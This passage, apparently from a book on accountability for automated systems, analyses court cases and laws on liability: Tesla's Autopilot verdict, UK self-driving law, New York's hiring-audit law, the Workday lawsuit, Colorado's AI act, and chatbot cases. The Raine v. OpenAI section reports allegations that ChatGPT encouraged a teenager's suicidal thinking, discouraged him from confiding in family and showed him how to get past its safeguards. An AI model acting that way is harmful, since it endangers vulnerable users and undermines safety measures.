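On 25 April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

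Tesla had settled many similar cases or had them dismissed. This time it refused a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported, and went to trial. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). It valued the couple's losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

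The plaintiffs had argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. They also relied on how Tesla had promoted Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's pre-trial commentary, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, suggested that juries might more readily blame designers who marketed their systems as the start of an "autonomous" future.

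The jury could hold the driver mainly responsible without letting the company off, which the Arizona prosecutors did not do and participants in the bank experiments could not. But Tesla owed only its own share of the losses, since Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. The other $86.43 million was McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Without the punitive damages, the verdict would have left most of the loss with McGee, who, like most drivers, probably couldn't cover it, even though the jury found Tesla partly at fault.

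### The missing crash data

The car had sent Tesla a "snapshot" of the crash, a package of data from which engineers can reconstruct what the cameras detected and how the software responded. The plaintiffs asked for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla replied that it couldn't find the package and thought the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot and found that Tesla had received it. A hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart helped them, according to The Spokesman-Review.

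Electrek (2025) described years of deception by Tesla, including towards the police. Judge Beth Bloom reached a milder conclusion in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She held that Tesla had possessed the data all along and had negligently failed to find it, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy evidence. She refused to decide the case against Tesla on this ground, and ordered it to pay the costs its failure had caused.

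Bloom's decision rests on a full review of the evidence and deserves more weight than a news site's account. It still leaves companies with a weak incentive to search carefully. Bloom found that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case, but that was only because they had recovered the data themselves. A plaintiff without a capable hacker would have gone to trial without the data and never known there was anything to complain about.

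In October 2025 a different Florida judge, in state court, did find that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two 2023 orders to produce documents, CleanTechnica (2025) reported. Some later coverage attributed this finding to the Benavides case, apparently by mistake.

In Tempe, by contrast, Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data. Investigators who cannot award damages may get better cooperation, and they also have legal powers and technical staff that an injured person lacks.

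### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had died in committee in March.

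Much of the money depends on how to apply a Florida rule that caps punitive damages at three times compensation. In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that the cap should be based on the compensation Tesla itself owed (Tesla, 2025). That would reduce the $200 million in punitive damages to $127.7 million, three times Tesla's $42.57 million share. A cap based on the couple's full losses would be $387 million and leave the award unchanged. Tesla also argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensation Tesla owed.

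The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by trade associations for insurers and technology firms, makes the best case for Tesla. It points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have saved him from his own recklessness. Braking for objects outside the lane could also cause collisions by stopping the car unnecessarily. If huge awards lead companies to remove a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes, more people will die, and their deaths will not come before a court.

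This is a serious argument about automatic braking but a less convincing one about blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, which would have required the car to do less. The brief also argues that Florida law bars punitive damages when a product meets all industry standards. Read that way, the law would reward what Hood calls herding, because companies could avoid punitive damages by all leaving out the same safeguard.

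### Who answers for the car in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle responsibility before a crash. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if, with no one watching the road, it can drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, a regulator can fine that company, order it to fix the fault or withdraw the authorisation.

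The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, the car's behaviour cannot make this person guilty of an offence such as speeding or careless driving. They must still be fit to take over, keep the car insured and make sure children wear seat belts.

The Act makes it a crime to give regulators false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they require, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Managers who consented to the offence can also face prosecution. But a company can still stay silent about anything regulators haven't thought to demand. Boeing, for example, defended itself by saying that nobody had required it to send the "catastrophic" test result.

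The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Both had a duty to watch the road, so British law would treat them as ordinary drivers. The Act addresses cases like Tesla's by making it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself.

### One crash under two sets of rules

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. Suppose a car is driving itself along a British motorway while its owner answers emails, as the authorised system allows. The car fails to recognise a mechanic kneeling beside a broken-down van and injures her.

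| | Fault system | British scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | Against the owner, then the manufacturer | Against the car's insurer |
| What the mechanic must prove | That the owner was careless, or that a defect in the car caused her injury | That the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, and what she lost |
| The owner's position | Argues that the software was driving | Immune from prosecution for how the car drove |
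| Who must prove what against the manufacturer | The mechanic must prove a defect or carelessness | The insurer must prove the same, after paying her |
| Who bears the loss if nobody can explain the software's error | The mechanic | The insurer |

Under fault-based liability, the owner has a good defence because the driving system allowed him to look away. If he isn't liable, his insurer doesn't have to pay either. The mechanic then has to pursue the manufacturer, which may blame the supplier of its sensors or maps. British product law spares her from proving carelessness, but she must still prove that the car was defective, probably using software records that the manufacturer holds.

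The 2018 law postpones that dispute until the injured person has been paid. People can still argue about what "caused" means. If a cyclist swerves in front of a self-driving car, a court may have to decide whether the car caused the accident. The insurer can also reduce the payment if the injured person was careless, as Herzberg arguably was.

Insurers are better placed than victims to pursue a manufacturer. If proving a software defect costs £500,000, nobody with a claim worth £200,000 will try. An insurer that has paid 30 such claims involving the same model has £6 million at stake and can use the same experts for all of them. But raising premiums may be cheaper than suing, particularly if the claims are spread across several insurers. Car owners would then pay for the manufacturer's mistakes, and the company would have less financial reason to prevent them. The regulator's power to fine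 the company or withdraw its authorisation matters most in that case.

### What is in force, and the problem of the handover

Little of this scheme operates yet. The 2018 insurance law took effect in 2021, but it covers only cars on an official list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. That Act will apply the insurance law to authorised cars instead. The central rules on authorisation and immunity are not yet in force, and the government aims to have the whole framework working in the second half of 2027. The government brought forward the permit rules for driverless taxis and buses so that pilots could begin from spring 2026.

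The main criticism concerns the car's request for the person to take over. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity for a set period after this request, then becomes responsible as an ordinary driver even if they haven't responded. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when it was not urgent, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People would hurry more in an emergency, but they could have their hands on the wheel before they understood the traffic around them. International rules for one kind of motorway system allow ten seconds before the car starts to stop itself. The House of Commons Transport Committee warned in 2023 that drivers would get less practice but have to take over in the most difficult conditions.

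The moral crumple zone could therefore shrink to a few seconds without disappearing. A company has a reason to hand back control whenever its software is struggling, because the driver will then be blamed for the next mistake. The Act limits this by requiring the system to give the driver enough time to take over and to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond. The alert in Tempe, 0.2 seconds before impact, would clearly fail that test, but an alert eight or ten seconds before impact would be harder to judge. Regulators could help by counting crashes soon after a handover as well as those before it. American regulators already require companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting one by switching its software off at the last moment.

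## Hiring software: New York's audit law and the Workday lawsuit

Many American employers use software to score, rank and filter job applicants so that recruiters have fewer applications to read. Its mistakes are harder to notice than a car crash, because rejected applicants usually get a short email or no answer, and rarely learn whether a person or a program made the decision. New York City makes employers publish statistics about such tools. In California, a rejected applicant is suing Workday, which supplies them.

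### The audit and the impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, as PIP hired TÜV Rheinland. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

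The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For a tool that selects applicants, this rate is the selection rate, or the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. For a tool that scores applicants, it is the share who score above the overall median.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for the men and 0.8 for the women.

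The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This federal rule of thumb is called the four-fifths rule. The ratio alone doesn't establish whether a method illegally discriminates.

The employer must post a summary of the audit in the careers section of its website, with the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer that publishes terrible results keep using the tool. The idea was that applicants would avoid such employers and vendors would improve their products to keep customers.

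### How an employer decides whether it is covered

The city's rules apply only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Suppose two employers buy the same program. One gives its score 40% of the weight in each decision, and gives an interview and a written test 30% each. This employer needs an audit because the score has the most weight. The other gives the interview 40% and the score and test 30% each, so it doesn't need one. An applicant to both would notice no difference. Many employers probably have no written weights, and a recruiter who follows the program's ranking nearly every time can still say, perhaps sincerely, that the ranking was only one consideration.

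The definition gives employers a reason to rely less on software, which may be what some council members wanted. But each employer decides for itself whether the definition covers its use of software, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

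Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept the results private. It might have emailed a missing notice to applicants, and some documents may be hard to find. Only some of these cases are violations, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a state in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

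Employers' replies suggest that the law's coverage matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops, where automated screening may be more common.

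The published results also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a related study by Groves and colleagues, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

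A cautious lawyer might recommend keeping a bad audit private. If the city finds out, it can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to the EEOC or to a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The law therefore makes silence safest for the employers whose results applicants most need to see. The obvious remedy is to require employers to send every audit to a public register, which would also let researchers compare results from year to year.

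### What a published audit can miss

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. Still, some employers did publish unflattering figures.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that 20 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120 = 0.33 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 60 / 120 = 0.5 and the ratio 1. When an audit reports 0.8, the true ratio could therefore be anywhere from a clear failure to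 equal selection rates for women and men.

Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, but even the milder one leaves considerable doubt about tools that appeared to pass.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and in one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores can't reveal anything about the tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but it didn't publish how many applicants were in each group.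 Employers and vendors can use a flawed audit as a presentational strategy even if they didn't cause its flaws.

### The city found one violation and the state found 17

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

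The department had looked at 32 companies and found one violation, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. State reviewers found 17 potential violations in the same group. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

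All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were among the employers trying hardest to comply. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked published audits, but not how many employers should have published one and didn't.

Complaining was also hard. When state reviewers phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants, most of their calls never reached the department. In a near-perfect example of an accountability sink, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

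The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

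Limited resources are a real constraint for the department, which also polices many other businesses. But its argument about non-compliance is circular, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, and the employers most likely to be breaking the law are those that never told them. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. Under the accepted recommendations, the department may get better at judging published audits but still not look for missing ones.

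### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them turned him down, often within minutes or overnight, which he takes as a sign that no human read his applications. In 2023 he sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions and that its platform only helps them organise and rank applicants, according to UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*. This is ordinarily a strong defence, because federal discrimination law applies mainly to employers and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer.

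But the law also covers an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could try to prove that Workday was one. On this theory, an employer that lets a vendor's software reject applicants or recommend whom to advance has delegated part of its traditional job to the vendor, and the vendor can be liable for how the software does it. The theory doesn't cover a company that sells recruiters a spreadsheet, because the recruiters still do the sorting. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the ruling was meant partly to avoid loopholes in liability, and that the EEOC supported the agency theory.

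Delegation here therefore leaves the employer liable and makes the delegate liable as well, unlike in most of the earlier cases. If the delegate weren't liable, someone like Mobley would have to sue a hundred employers separately, each with its own lawyers and only a few of the relevant records.

Workday's objection still has some merit, because the same scores can produce very different results depending on where each customer sets the cut-off. An employer that interviews the top 5% may exclude far more older applicants than one that interviews the top half. Workday can't control that choice, but it can compare results across many customers, which no single employer can do.

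### From one applicant to 15,000

Mobley's age claim rests on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it. On 16 May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. People must opt in to a collective action, unlike a class action, which usually includes everyone affected unless they opt out.

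This early certification let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants. It was not a ruling on whether the software discriminated, and Workday could contest the certification again once both sides had gathered evidence. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," Lin replied, as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. She also thought that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire the applicant.

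In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. This makes private lawsuits more important. HR Dive reported that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two appeals courts elsewhere have taken. Lin has since ruled that Workday must face the claims, including those about age and race, which the company denies, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

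More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs have also asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the existing collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

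To belong to the collective, applicants must show that one of Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday's most damaging argument is that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants got these outcomes more often where the feature was on, but neither side can tell without applicants' ages.

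Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the 15,000 may have to pursue their claims separately, and few will find that worthwhile over one lost job. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software treats anyone unfairly.

### What each route has brought into the open

| | Local Law 144 | *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|---|
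| Who must answer | The employer | The vendor |
| Who can start the process | The city, usually after a complaint | Rejected applicants who can find a lawyer |
| What the public has learned | Results by race and sex for 116 audits, some based on pooled or artificial data | Who built the features, who configures them and how many of the employers in the case used them |
| What remains hidden | Unpublished audits, the weight each employer gives a score, and results by age or disability | Whether the software scored most of the people who joined, and how results differ by age |
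| Possible consequence | A fine for not publishing, but none for a biased tool | Damages, and perhaps an order to change the software |

The New York law and the lawsuit could each provide something the other lacks. Workday says most of the 15,000 have no proof that a covered tool assessed them, and a notice under the New York law would give applicants that proof. A court can order a company to hand over records that it would never post on a careers page. But the law's required audit categories don't include age, so even a perfect New York audit would have given Mobley no information about it. The City Council could add age, although employers would then have to collect ages, which many applicants would be wary of giving.

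Wright and colleagues identify one possible effect of the New York law on employers' behaviour. One employer told them it had stopped using hiring software for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it still used such software elsewhere. It is unknown whether this made its hiring fairer, because nobody audits human recruiters.

### Duties on the employer, information with the vendor

New York put the law's duties on employers partly because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally examine the vendor's training data or how its model works. So an employer may have to answer for something it can't inspect, much as Harley did with Grenfell's panels.

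Software contracts commonly reinforce this division by making the customer responsible for using the product lawfully. A vendor can go further with an indemnity clause, which requires the employer to reimburse it for any claim. If a court ordered a vendor to pay $700,000 for its own part in discriminating against applicants, such a clause could make the employer cover the full amount. The vendor would then have little financial reason to fix the model. Most contracts for hiring software are private, so it is hard to know how common these clauses are. Colorado legislators' decision to void some of them is the clearest public evidence that they matter.

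### Colorado's attempt to give duties to both

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring software, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required annual impact assessments. The state later postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original law never came into force.

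Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, sets out the duties of developers and deployers. Developers must tell deployers the tool's purpose, its known limits, the kinds of data they trained it on and how to use it properly. Deployers must keep records and tell people in advance that they use the tool. Within 30 days of a bad outcome, they must explain to the person the decision, the tool's part in it, and how to correct wrong data or ask for human review.

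That explanation could be more useful to a rejected applicant than a New York audit, because it is about their own application. It would also supply the evidence missing in the Workday case. But with the impact assessments gone, nobody has to calculate how the tool treats different groups. An older applicant might receive a plausible explanation and never learn that the tool rejected older people twice as often as younger people.

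The law also changes how vendors and employers share liability in discrimination lawsuits. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the old rule as joint and several liability and the new one as comparative fault, with developers liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Suppose an applicant loses $100,000, and a court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant gets $30,000 under comparative fault, whereas under joint and several liability the employer would have to pay the full $100,000. The new rule is better for an employer that a vendor misled, but it gives employers less reason to choose a vendor that could pay its share of damages.

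In return, the law voids clauses that shield a developer or deployer from liability for its own discrimination through such a tool, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. This is probably the law's best defence against blame avoidance, because it works without anyone having to inspect the contracts.

Whether the duties apply still depends on how much a tool influences the decision, and the same kind of question let New York employers exempt themselves. Colorado's attorney general is trying to answer it through detailed rules, and the October draft includes a presumption about when a tool has material influence. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for a narrower presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. A presumption would help if it made the company prove that its software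 had little influence on the decision. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

When Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed the new duties in *A view from DC* on 20 November, they were still due to start on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated, and the attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Enforcement may start later than January because Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. In mid-2026, LawFuel reported that a stay would block enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

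## Court defences that blame the chatbot, the user or a human reviewer

Workday argues that the employers who buy its software make the hiring decisions. A company that deals directly with the public has no business customer to blame, but it can blame the chatbot, its user or the employee who reviewed its output. Courts have rejected two such defences, in disputes over a plane ticket and a publisher's reputation, and have yet to rule on two more in cases involving deaths.

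### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for a refund. Air Canada refused because it doesn't give the discount after the journey. A page linked from the chatbot's answer gave the correct rule, and an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

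In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, had to decide whether the airline had negligently misled a customer. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, attributes the phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline, but it was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument.

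Air Canada's other two arguments were better. It said its contract terms protected it, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. It also argued that a link led to the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and an airline with more at stake would have argued the case more carefully. The principle is still sound. Schneier points out that if companies were liable for the mistakes of their employees but not those of their software, they would have a reason to replace employees with software.

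### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are short generated answers that appear with ordinary search results. In January 2026 a Munich publishing house found that searching for its online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word. The overview linked the publisher to unrelated companies and accused it of tricking customers into subscriptions. The first source cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

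The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to a web form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

In court, Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German courts generally don't require search engines to act until someone has reported an obvious violation, since no search engine can check the whole internet. Google added that sensible users can see from the links that an overview is based on other websites, and know not to trust AI blindly. It also submitted bad customer reviews of the publisher and noted that the overview had since changed.

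The regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google on 28 May. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they organised and evaluated the material in new words and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anyone. The judges accepted that users might be able to check the answer, but held that this doesn't excuse a false one, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

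The court's most important argument was that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious falsehood might have no one to hold responsible. The linked websites weren't liable to the publisher because they hadn't made the false claims.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is narrow, however. It is an interim order that bars Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it awards no damages. The publisher only had to make its case credible, not prove it in full, and the court rejected two of its requests. The judges also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because this publisher had complained twice. Google told Xpert.Digital that it would appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*,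 2026).

Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it survives. He estimates that they produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an overview, and most errors defame nobody. Google told the court that liability would make AI search impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

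### OpenAI and the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) names several OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unidentified employees and investors. It includes claims for negligence and strict liability, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations.

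In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused a teenager's death by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

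OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work. According to the complaint, one of ChatGPT's answers had shown him how to get past the safeguards.

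The argument about causation is much stronger than the one about the terms. A jury could well conclude that a boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts might have died even without ChatGPT. The referrals to help matter too, though they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger, which may help the parents. Misuse, by contrast, is generally a complete defence to product liability in California only if the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen it, and a company that prohibits a use has usually foreseen it. Adam's parents are also suing partly for their own loss, though a jury might still reduce their award if it found him partly at fault.

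No jury has considered these defences yet. In early 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated twelve similar cases, including *Raine*, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July, some also against Microsoft, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coordination lets families share the cost of experts and documents, though the litigation may last for years.

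### UnitedHealth's human reviewers

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The patients were in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older people that the government largely pays for. In 2023 the families of patients who had died brought a class action. Killoran and Park (2026) summarise both sides in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*. The families allege that nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

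The families base their 90% error rate on the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed, and no court has found that the error rate was 90%. The share reversed on appeal can differ greatly from the error rate across all denials. If the insurer denied 1,000 claims, 10 patients appealed and 9 won, the appeals would show that 9 denials were wrong and 1 was right, but the other 990 would be untested. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among the rest may well be lower. Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole also fully or partly reversed about 82% of the denials that patients appealed in 2023, according to the health research group KFF.

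These figures don't clear UnitedHealth either. An insurer that loses nine out of ten appeals has good reason to re-examine some of the denials that nobody appealed, which would have given a much better estimate of the error rate.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode the state laws behind them. He let the families pursue their claims that UnitedHealth had breached its contracts and its duty of good faith. The company had told customers in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, so the families can try to prove that software made them instead. The case was still under way when Killoran and Park published their article in April 2026.

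UnitedHealth's defence is legitimate if the reviewers really decided. Federal guidance lets these insurers use software as an aid, as long as they consider each patient's circumstances. A prediction based on thousands of earlier patients could help a nurse notice an unusually long stay. But a reviewer's signature doesn't show how much freedom they had. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If that is right, a case manager who often disagreed with the tool would have missed the target.

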